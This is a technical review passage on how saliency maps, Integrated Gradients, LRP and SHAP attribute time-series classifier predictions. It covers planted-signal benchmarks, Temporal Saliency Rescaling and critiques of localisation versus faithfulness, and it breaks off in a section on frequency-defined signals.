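# Broad and Unstable Explanations of Time-Series Models by Saliency Maps, LRP and SHAP

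## How attribution methods score a time series

Attribution methods give each input value a score for its part in one prediction by a trained machine-learning model. Engineers and clinicians use them on models that classify time series, such as a network that detects rhythm disorders from electrocardiograms or one that detects machine faults from sensor data. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the recording, and users take the bright parts as the evidence behind the prediction. The best-known methods are saliency maps, which are computed from the model's gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory. Researchers developed and tested most of these methods on photographs and text. On time series, the heatmaps often spread over whole time steps or whole recordings, change when the input has hardly changed, or look much the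 same whatever the model predicts.

### The grid and the models

A multivariate time series is a grid. Each row is a channel, which is one variable recorded over time, such as one sensor or one ECG lead. Each column is a time step. A cell is one channel at one step, and it is the smallest unit that can receive a score. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, write the input as $X \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times T}$, for $N$ channels and $T$ steps. The classifier takes the whole grid and returns one number per class, $S_1(X), \dots, S_C(X)$. For a chosen class $c$, the attribution method returns a second grid of the same shape, the attribution map $R(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times T}$. The test recordings in that paper have 50 channels and 50 steps, so the map for one prediction contains 2,500 scores. *Temporal Island Sparse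 Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out that gradient methods score each cell independently of its neighbours in time, and that the map has no temporal structure of its own.

The experiments repeatedly use three types of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its gates (multipliers between 0 and 1) set how much of that memory is kept at each step. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides learned filters along the time axis, and its deeper layers cover longer stretches. A transformer compares every time step with every other and combines them using learned weights.

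### Scores from derivatives

Write $f$ for the class score $S_c$ and $x_i$ for a single cell, with $i$ running over the whole grid. The plain gradient is the slope of the class score with respect to that cell:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map uses the gradient to measure how much the class score would change if one cell of the input, meaning one variable at one time step, changed by a tiny amount. Many implementations keep only the absolute value, so they don't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. The gradient can also mislead where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero,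 so the input gets no credit even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is exactly the amount that the cell adds to the total. The price is that a cell with the value zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a map of this kind can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black has the value 0. Analysts commonly rescale each channel to an average of zero before training, and then a reading at its average drops out of the map however much the model relies on it. (Maps that follow the size of the signal are a related problem, and one that matters for heart recordings.)

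SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Their reason is that slopes fluctuate at scales too small to mean anything. When they changed an image too slightly for a person to see, the slopes for a single pixel still changed a great deal, even though the classifier stayed correct throughout. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the value range and saw little gain beyond 50 copies, but they judged both by looking at pictures, so both figures need to be checked again before they are used on sensor data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that the signed average above is the exact gradient of a smoothed version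 of the model, but the average of absolute values, which some software computes instead, is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat region by averaging slopes along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline $x'$, the value that stands for an absent input, and ends at the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

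In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. Sensor data has no such obvious baseline, since zero may be an ordinary reading, and besides zero analysts also use the channel's mean or samples from other recordings.

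### Scores passed back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP. It starts with the class score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input. The usual rule for the division is the epsilon rule. If neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ from the activations $a_i$ below it, then

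$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. It also absorbs some relevance when contributions are weak or cancel each other, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) explains. The share of relevance that belongs to the constant $b_j$ does not reach the inputs either, because $b_j$ does not depend on them. The scores at the input therefore need not add up to the output.

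LRP takes more setup than a gradient because someone has to choose its backward rules. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes a separate rule for each type of layer. The gates of an LSTM are hard to handle because they multiply signals instead of adding them. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses the common solution, which treats the gates as fixed weights and gives them no relevance.

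For many networks, LRP's epsilon rule gives the same map as gradient times input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this holds if every nonlinearity is a ReLU and $\epsilon$ is negligible. A ReLU either passes its input unchanged or blocks it, so the ratio of output to input, which LRP uses, equals the slope, which the gradient uses. Matching heatmaps from the two methods on such a network are therefore only one piece of evidence. With sigmoid units, the ratio can become very large when the input is near zero, and in their tests the epsilon rule then failed to produce meaningful maps. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, propagates each activation's difference from a baseline instead of the activation itself.

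### Scores from removing cells

Occlusion needs no derivatives. It replaces a cell with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the change:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

Replacing each cell of a 50-by-50 grid separately takes 2,500 extra model runs. Replacing blocks of cells is faster, but Ancona and colleagues show on images that block size changes which parts stand out. Single-cell occlusion also misses repeated information. If two cells contain the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Time series are prone to this because of autocorrelation, the dependence of a value on earlier values of the same series.

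The Shapley value gets around the blind spot by removing inputs in every possible combination. It treats the prediction as the joint winnings of a set $P$ of players, the units that the method includes or removes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the players in $S$ are present. The bracket is the difference that player $i$ makes on joining them, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those players come before $i$ in a random order. The Shapley value is thus the average difference that $i$ makes over all orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. A model cannot run with cells missing, so they define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values that remain. In practice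 most software takes a shortcut that assumes independent inputs, and fills the gaps from $M$ background recordings $x^{(m)}$:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(x_S, x^{(m)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

With 2,500 cells as players there are $2^{2500}$ subsets, so every practical version relies on sampling. Shapley value sampling draws random orders for adding the players. Kernel SHAP draws random subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the $\phi_i$. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP are faster approximations for neural networks. Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Deep SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. Players can also be time windows or groups of channels, and methods such as *GRAIL* (2026) fill the gaps left by absent players with a generative model to keep the artificial recordings realistic. The choice of players and the way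 the gaps are filled both alter the scores.

Occlusion and sampled SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on models that have no gradients. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) leaves out gradient methods because two of its classifiers, Hydra and MultiRocket, do not learn by gradients.

### One model, two rankings

The methods can disagree even on a model with two inputs. Let $f = 2a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, so the output is 6. The table uses zero as the baseline.

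| Method | Needs from the model | Choices left to the user | Scores for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivatives at the input | Signed or absolute | 2 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at noisy copies | Noise level, number of copies | 2 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives at the input | None | 2 and 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives at 20 to 300 points | Baseline, number of steps | 2 and 4 |
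| LRP, small epsilon | Weights and activations of every layer | A rule for each layer type | 2 and 4 |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Baseline, size of block | 2 and 4 |
| SHAP | Outputs | Players, background data, number of samples | 2 and 4 |

The slope is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ everywhere, so the plain gradient ranks $a$ first. Multiplying each slope by its input's value gives 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, which ranks $b$ first. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes, which are constant, so it gives the same scores. LRP splits a relevance of 6 in the proportion 2 to 4. In SHAP, $a$ adds 2 and $b$ adds 4, whichever is added first.

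Attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently without any of them being wrong, because they can answer different questions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor who holds \$100,000 in a fund that multiplies it by 1.05 over ten years and \$1,000 in another that multiplies it by 10. An extra dollar would earn more in the second fund, but the first fund supplied \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. They call an attribution local if it measures the effect of a small change, such as the extra dollar, and global if it measures how much each input contributed to the total. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the epsilon rule of LRP and occlusion all give the same attributions on a linear model when the baseline is zero.

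Changing the baseline can undo the flip. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP reduces to the weight times the input's difference from its mean, $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. If $a$ averages 0 and $b$ averages 4 in the background data, the scores become 2 and 0. Because $b$ equals its average, it contributes nothing to the difference between this case and the average one, and $a$ ranks first again.

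Real networks are nonlinear, which makes the results of the definitions differ more. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients scores the inputs ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is partly subjective.

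Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, meaning of absence, path and kind of perturbation. They apply this rule to a well-known finding by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. If the comparison is between a plain gradient and Kernel SHAP, we should expect a low correlation.

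The rule rightly discounts much of the alarming evidence, but Sarpong and Commey themselves make an exception. If one method ranks the inputs differently from run to run with every setting fixed, the method is at fault. A clear definition also doesn't make a map useful if the map highlights everything.

### Three separate complaints

A broad map highlights many cells that carry no information about the prediction. If only one channel out of fifty holds the signal at step 20 and the map colours all fifty at that step, the user learns when the signal occurred but not in which channel. Ismail and colleagues measure this using precision, the share of the highlighting that falls on informative cells, and recall, the share of informative cells that are highlighted. Broad maps have high recall and low precision. These measures matter because the same scores may look sharp or diffuse depending on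 the colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues advise capping scores at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

An unstable map changes a lot when the input, the window, the background data or the random seed changes a little and the prediction stays the same. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, test for one form of this by searching for the largest change in the map within a small radius $r$ around the recording:

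$$\max_{\lVert \hat X - X \rVert \le r} \lVert R(\hat X) - R(X) \rVert$$

A small change to the input may alter the model's internal workings even when its answer stays the same, and a faithful map should then change too. A method that gave every cell of every recording the same score would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful only if the map is also specific. Some ways of making a map more stable, such as heavy averaging, could make it broader.

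The remaining complaint is that a map can be broad across predictions as well as across cells, so that a healthy recording and a diseased one get the same map. Löffler and colleagues check for this by comparing the maps for the most likely and the least likely class of the same recording. With only two classes, the comparison needs signed scores, because the two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are exact opposites and have identical absolute values. Ismail and colleagues compare the maps with chance by shuffling the values of a map from a randomly picked method and testing whether the real maps do any better. Löffler and colleagues also replace the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes.

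### Finding the signal and reflecting the model

Researchers judge attribution maps by two standards, and a map can meet one and fail the other. Localisation is how well a map finds the cells where the informative signal lies in the data. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the trained model uses. If two channels carry identical copies of a signal and the network uses only one, a faithful map highlights that channel and misses half of the informative cells. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as a recording artefact outside the segment that an expert marked, a faithful map gets a poor localisation score because it highlights the artefact, even though the user needs to know about it. Löffler and colleagues therefore treat localisation as meaningful only for a method that has already proved faithful.

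Researchers can measure localisation when they know where the signal is, most easily by planting it themselves. Ismail and colleagues warn that even then, a model may not need every informative cell to predict correctly. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of what a network uses. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which replaces highly scored cells and measures how much the prediction changes. This can produce off-manifold inputs, which are unlike any recording in the data, so the prediction may change because the input is unusual rather than because the model relied on the replaced cells.

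People can informally check a heatmap of a photograph by seeing whether the highlighted area for "gazelle" falls on the gazelle or on the grass. Sensor recordings rarely contain such recognisable features, although there are exceptions, such as gait patterns, where the shape of the curve has a known meaning. Löffler and colleagues observe that even a domain expert cannot easily judge whether a time-series map shows the model's reasoning or the features that really separate the classes. Visual inspection is a weak test even for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by the input makes the picture's edges appear in the map whether or not the model uses them. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their expectations over those that match the network's behaviour.

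## Experiments that plant a known signal in the data

To test localisation, researchers generate recordings with a planted signal. In *xaitimesynth*, a paper on a software package for such tests, Baer (2026) writes the usual recipe as $x = n + f$. The background $n$ may be random noise, a trend or a regular wave. The feature $f$ differs between the classes and is zero outside a chosen window, which the software stores as the correct location. Baer lists eight time-series studies that use data of this kind. The oldest is the 2020 benchmark in which Ismail and colleagues found that maps tend to highlight whole time steps.

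### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues filled each channel of their 50-by-50 grids independently with noise. They then added 1 to a block of cells in positive-class recordings and subtracted 1 in negative-class recordings. The noise came from seven processes: plain Gaussian noise, a noisy sine wave, a wave of varying amplitude and frequency, two kinds of autoregressive series (each value carries over part of the last one), a nonlinear series with a longer memory, and a mixture of Gaussian processes. Combining ten layouts of the block with the seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets.

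In the Middle Box layout, the block sits in the centre of the grid, and in Moving Box its position changes from recording to recording. The block normally covers more than 35 percent of all cells, but both layouts also have a small version that covers less than 10 percent. The Rare Time layouts mark most channels during a short window, while the Rare Feature layouts mark a few channels for most of the recording. Both use under 5 percent of the cells and come in fixed and moving versions. In the two remaining layouts, the class depends on the block's position, not on the sign of the constant.

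Ismail and colleagues used an LSTM, an LSTM with an added attention layer over earlier inputs, a TCN and a transformer. Their main results cover only models with accuracy above 95 percent. They drew maps with ten methods, which did not include LRP: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP, three ways of removing or shuffling cells, and Shapley value sampling.

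A deletion test usually removes a fixed number of cells. Ismail and colleagues removed a fixed share of the total score, because scores fell roughly exponentially with rank, and two cells next to each other in the ranking could have very different values. For a share $d$, they took cells from the top of the ranking until

$$\frac{\sum_{(i,t) \in H_d} R_{i,t}}{\sum_{i,t} R_{i,t}} \approx d$$

where $H_d$ is the set of cells taken so far. They replaced these cells with fresh draws from the noise process, measured the accuracy again, and repeated this for $d$ from 0 to 100 percent. They argue that the masked recordings therefore still follow the training distribution. That is slightly too strong, since a box with half its cells erased never occurs in training, but fresh noise is much closer to the training data than a block of zeros would be in most of these datasets.

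The same sets give precision and recall. With $G$ for the informative cells, the two measures are

$$\text{precision}_d = \frac{\sum_{H_d \cap G} R_{i,t}}{\sum_{H_d} R_{i,t}}, \qquad \text{recall}_d = \frac{\sum_{H_d \cap G} R_{i,t}}{\sum_{G} R_{i,t}}$$

Precision and recall both add up scores instead of counting cells, which makes recall lenient. Suppose that a map gives one informative cell a score of 9 and the other nine a score of 0. Once $H_d$ includes the first cell, recall is 1, even though the map identifies only one of the ten informative cells. Ismail and colleagues summarise the values over all masking levels as areas under the precision curve, the recall curve and the precision-recall curve.

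### The right time step, but every channel

The networks had learned the task, so a good method should have picked out the block. In the example maps for Middle Box and Rare Feature, many combinations of network and method did not. For Rare Time, the maps highlighted the correct time steps, but they did so in nearly every channel, whatever its value.

Ismail and colleagues also scored time steps and channels separately. A step counted as informative if any channel carried signal at that step, and a channel counted as informative if it carried signal at any step. The methods identified informative steps better than informative channels. For channels, recall was very high but precision was very low, as happens when a map is broad.

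The choice of network affected precision and recall most, and Ismail and colleagues saw no clear differences between attribution methods. With the LSTM, masking the top-scored cells reduced accuracy about as fast as masking cells chosen at random. A steep fall in accuracy also did not guarantee a good map, because the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, a follow-up to the benchmark, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) subtracted the precision area of random scores from that of six gradient-based methods and averaged the differences over the ten layouts. For the LSTM, all six methods did worse than random scores, by 0.083 to 0.113. A likely reason is that gradients fade in recurrent networks, which pushes the scores towards the last time steps. The transformer's differences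 ran from −0.054 to 0.069, close to chance. For the TCN, every method did clearly better than chance, and the choice of method mattered. The plain gradient beat random scores by 0.106, Integrated Gradients by 0.233 and Deep SHAP by 0.263. "Hardly better than random" therefore fits the results for the LSTM and the transformer, but not for the TCN.

### The same data as an image and as a single channel

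Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary image network because these methods had a good reputation on photographs. The network treats channels and time steps as the two dimensions of an image. Its gradients were largest where both the step and the channel were informative, whereas the TCN's gradients were large at informative steps regardless of channel.

They also reshaped 784-pixel handwritten digits into one channel of 784 steps, two channels of 392 steps, or 28 channels of 28 steps. The TCN's maps were readable with one channel but already hard to interpret with two. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of networks because it depends on looking at a few digits. Part of the one-channel maps' success also comes from having only one channel, which makes it impossible to highlight the wrong one.

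Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods fail when the data has both time and channels and the scores mix the two. They described this as an observation and called the exact mathematical mechanism an open question. They also warned against treating time series as images, because this often reduces accuracy.

Photographs differ from sensor data in another way that could make the methods look better than they are. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) notes that the red, green and blue channels of a photograph all contain necessary information, while a multivariate recording often has channels that contribute nothing to the decision or even hinder it. Spreading scores over every channel therefore does little harm on a photograph.

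### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Because the maps were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately and multiply the results. Their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, works on top of any attribution method $R$:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each time step $t$, set all channels at that step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The sum is the time score $\Delta^{\text{time}}_t$.
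3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, set one channel $i$ at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The sum is the channel score $\Delta^{\text{feature}}_i$. Steps below the threshold get a channel score of zero.
4. Give each cell the product $\Delta^{\text{feature}}_i \times \Delta^{\text{time}}_t$.

The procedure measures how much masking changes the map, not the prediction. In a linear model, the plain gradient is the same for every input, so masking leaves the map unchanged and every cell gets a score of zero. Methods that add random noise are also a problem because their maps differ from run to run even without masking. Ismail and colleagues suspect that this is why SmoothGrad did not improve. Gradient SHAP, which also adds noise, did not improve either.

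The description of step 3 is ambiguous. The text describes masking channel $i$ at time $t$, but the formula sets the whole channel to zero. Following the formula produces a map that is the product of one profile over channels and one profile over time. Such a map can fit a rectangle perfectly, but it cannot show a signal in channel 1 at step 10 and channel 2 at step 40 without also highlighting channel 1 at step 40 and channel 2 at step 10. The planted boxes are rectangles, so the benchmark suits this version of the method. Rescaling also made the maps of handwritten digits look cleaner, though the digits are not rectangular.

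The procedure requires about $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ maps, if $\alpha$ stands for the share of time steps that the threshold excludes. A grid of 50 time steps by 50 channels needs 2,550 maps when no step is excluded and 300 when nine tenths are. Each map is a full run of the underlying method, so with no step excluded, Integrated Gradients with 50 points per map would need 127,500 gradient computations to explain one prediction. A variant that scores steps and channels independently needs only $T + N = 100$ maps, but its result is always the product of a time profile and a channel profile.

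The main comparison uses the TCN, with these areas:

| Method | Middle Box: precision-recall | Middle Box: precision | Middle Box: recall | Moving Box: precision-recall | Moving Box: precision | Moving Box: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
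| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Ismail and colleagues call the improvement substantial. The area under the precision-recall curve was 21 percent higher than with the plain gradient on Middle Box and 49 percent higher on Moving Box. It was 16 percent higher on both than with Deep SHAP, the best unmodified method in the table. But at a precision of 0.381, averaged over masking levels, more than 60 percent of the highlighting still falls on cells without signal.

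The table also lacks a row for random scores. In both layouts at normal size, more than 35 percent of the cells are informative, and random scores have an expected precision equal to that share. This suggests that the rescaled maps are not far from chance, though the comparison is rough because the areas depend on how the lowest masking levels enter the average. The relative gain on Moving Box is "substantial", but the quality of the resulting maps is modest. The table covers only one network and one base method.

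The evidence from masking is more favourable on Moving Box. Rescaling lowered the area under the accuracy curve from 95.35 to 84.00, so the network depended more on the cells ranked highest by the rescaled map than on those ranked highest by the original map. On Middle Box, the area fell only from 64.90 to 62.20.

### A repair during training

Rescaling leaves the network as it is. Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2021 to change the network instead, through saliency-guided training. At each training step they compute the gradient for every cell, replace the $k$ cells with the smallest gradients by random values from the normal range, and run the network on both versions of the recording. The loss combines the usual classification error with a penalty for any difference between the two outputs:

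$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda \, D_{KL}\big(f(X) \,\|\, f(\tilde X)\big)$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the masked recording, $y$ is the correct class and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. The penalty trains the network to ignore the cells it already treats as unimportant.

On the TCN, this raised precision relative to random scores for all six methods, for example from 0.106 to 0.168 for the plain gradient and from 0.233 to 0.291 for Integrated Gradients. On the transformer, precision fell for five of the six methods. On the LSTM, precision with Integrated Gradients rose from −0.083 to −0.024, which is still below chance.

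Training also takes longer. On a standard image task, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the memory requirement doubled. Since the procedure produces a different network, it can't explain a model that is already in use.

### Integrated Gradients beside newer methods

Newer studies mostly use a count-based area under the precision-recall curve, which *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) describes. The evaluator lowers a cut-off through the ranked scores and counts how many of the cells above it are informative. Random scores get an area close to the share of informative cells. These areas can't be compared with the score-weighted areas of 2020.

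Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) work with one-channel series in *ShapeX*. Their method learns short characteristic waveforms, called shapelets, and computes Shapley values for the stretches of a series that match them. They object that the signals planted in earlier experiments stand out by their height, so a method can score well by finding outliers. Their four datasets have 800 steps per series, and the class depends on either the number or the type of the inserted waveforms. In two of them, the waveforms are no taller than the background.

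*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of TimeX++. It trains a separate network to produce a mask that keeps little of the recording but preserves the classifier's prediction. The datasets with planted signals include SeqComb-MV, which has four channels, and LowVar, which has two.

| Dataset | Channels | Network | Integrated Gradients | TimeX++ | ShapeX | Source |
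|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 4 | Transformer | 0.330 | 0.759 | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| SeqComb-MV | 4 | LSTM | 0.237 | 0.405 | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| SeqComb-MV | 4 | Convolutional | 0.598 | 0.782 | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| LowVar | 2 | Transformer | 0.869 | 0.947 | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| FreqShapes | 1 | Convolutional | 0.991 | 0.913 | – | Zheng and colleagues |
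| Waveform number, taller | 1 | Transformer | 0.436 | 0.639 | 0.811 | Huang and colleagues |
| Waveform number, equal height | 1 | LSTM | 0.475 | 0.377 | 0.742 | Huang and colleagues |
| Waveform type, equal height | 1 | Convolutional | 0.343 | 0.116 | 0.695 | Huang and colleagues |
| Heart recordings, annotated | 1 | Transformer | 0.418 | 0.660 | 0.723 | Huang and colleagues |

Both groups are testing their own proposals, and in both papers the new method usually wins. TimeX++ does much worse in Huang and colleagues' tests. With a convolutional network or an LSTM, it scores below Integrated Gradients on all four of their planted datasets. Newer methods in general are not reliably better. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on LowVar, Dynamask and WinIT, two methods designed for time series, score 0.139 and 0.167, while Integrated Gradients scores 0.869.

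The choice of network matters as much as it did in 2020. On the four-channel data, the score for Integrated Gradients ranges from 0.237 with an LSTM to 0.598 with a convolutional network. A benchmark score for an attribution method therefore means little unless the network is named.

The four-channel result also indicates that gradient-based maps aren't always as broad as those of 2020. With the transformer, Integrated Gradients had an area of 0.748 under the precision curve but only 0.258 under the recall curve. The cells it scored highest were mostly correct, and its main fault was missing informative cells. Part of the contrast with 2020 comes from the measure, because Zheng and colleagues average over cut-offs from 0 to 1, and low scores spread across the grid count only at the lowest cut-offs.

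Neither paper's table of planted signals includes random scores. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) does include them, but it scores only time steps, so it cannot test whether a method finds the right channel. On SeqComb-MV, random scores reach 0.22, Kernel SHAP 0.24, Integrated Gradients 0.36 and DeepLIFT 0.57. On LowVar, random scores reach 0.08, Kernel SHAP 0.12 and Integrated Gradients 0.73 (with a standard deviation of 0.34). The paper's own network, also called TimeSliver and designed to be explainable, reaches 0.94 on SeqComb-MV and 0.99 on LowVar. Kernel SHAP is close to chance even at the easier task of finding the right time steps.

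The results on the heart recordings have to be interpreted separately because these data contain no planted signal. The labels mark the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each heartbeat, and the task is to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes answers that follow from how the data were generated, which can test fidelity to the model, from human annotations, which test only whether an explanation is plausible. Huang and colleagues name two other parts of the heartbeat, the P wave and the T wave, as informative, so a network could be right for reasons that the labels don't cover. The scores for Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ on these recordings match those of Zheng and colleagues to three decimals, so they look like the same measurement reprinted rather than a replication.

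ShapeX scores almost the same on the heart recordings whether it explains a transformer (0.723), a convolutional network (0.720) or an LSTM (0.721). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But ShapeX learns its waveforms from the class labels in the training data and uses the classifier only afterwards, to compute the Shapley values. The scores may be similar partly because the segments are the same for every network. If the three networks rely on different parts of the heartbeat, a faithful method should give different maps.

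### What the network needs from the planted signal

Comparing an explanation with the planted cells tests localisation. It may not test faithfulness, even when the planted feature is the only difference between the classes and the model is accurate. Researchers often assume that it does under these conditions, but the design of the 2020 benchmark shows how weak that assumption can be.

In Middle Box with plain Gaussian noise, each informative cell has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of $k$ such cells has a mean of $\pm k$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$, so its sign gives the correct class with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three cells are enough for 95.8 percent accuracy, and the box has more than 875. A network could therefore pass the accuracy threshold while ignoring nearly the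 whole box, and a map faithful to that network would have very low recall if the evaluator measured recall by counting cells.

A map with low precision can also be faithful. A network that adds up all 2,500 cells gets a sum of about $\pm 875$ with a standard deviation of 50, and classifies almost every recording correctly. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so its saliency map is flat. A network that finds the right time steps and adds up all the channels there would also succeed, and its faithful map would show whole columns, as Ismail and colleagues observed. Shrinking the box to 100 planted cells, or 4 percent of the grid, doesn't remove the problem, because the sum over all cells still gives the right class about 98 percent of the time.

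Nobody knows how closely the trained networks resemble these simple sums, but a close resemblance would fit the findings that the choice of network matters most and that an image network produces clean maps from the same data. Some of the breadth in the 2020 maps may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. This objection is weaker for the layouts where the class depends on the block's position, because a plain sum over the grid cannot tell those classes apart.

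When noise is autocorrelated, cells outside the box can help a network detect the planted signal. In the autoregressive datasets, each noise value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random part with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in a single cell has a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the network subtracts 0.9 times the last value before the box from the first value inside it, only the random part of the noise remains, and the planted constant is much easier to detect. The cell before the box is a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no relation to the class but can be used to cancel noise in another cell. Under the answer key, highlighting this cell is a mistake. Noise can be cancelled this way only along time, because the channels have independent noise.

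Baer warns that the way the data are generated may also leave unintended differences between the classes, which a network can exploit as a shortcut. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose judging explanations without any ideal answer to compare them with. A less radical option is to keep the artificial data but take the correct scores from the model's own behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this by changing inputs in controlled settings where the change creates no artefacts. The correct map for a network that adds up every channel would then be flat.

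## Experiments with signals defined by frequency

In the experiments so far, the signals had a fixed place in the grid, so an evaluator could mark the informative cells. But if a network separates slow oscillations from fast ones, the evidence is spread across the whole recording, and a correct attribution map has to cover all of it.

### A wave with 5 cycles in 100 steps

Take one channel with 100 steps that contains a single wave with 5 complete cycles, $x_n = \cos(2\pi \cdot 5n/100)$. A linear detector for this wave multiplies the series by a template of the same shape and adds up the products:

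$$f(x) = \frac{2}{100} \sum_{n=0}^{99} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 5n}{100}\right)$$

The output is 1 for this wave and 0 for a wave with, say, 4 or 6 cycles. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP all give each step its own term in the sum:

$$R_n = \frac{2}{100} \cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 5n}{100}\right) = \frac{1}{100}\left[1 + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 10n}{100}\right)\right]$$

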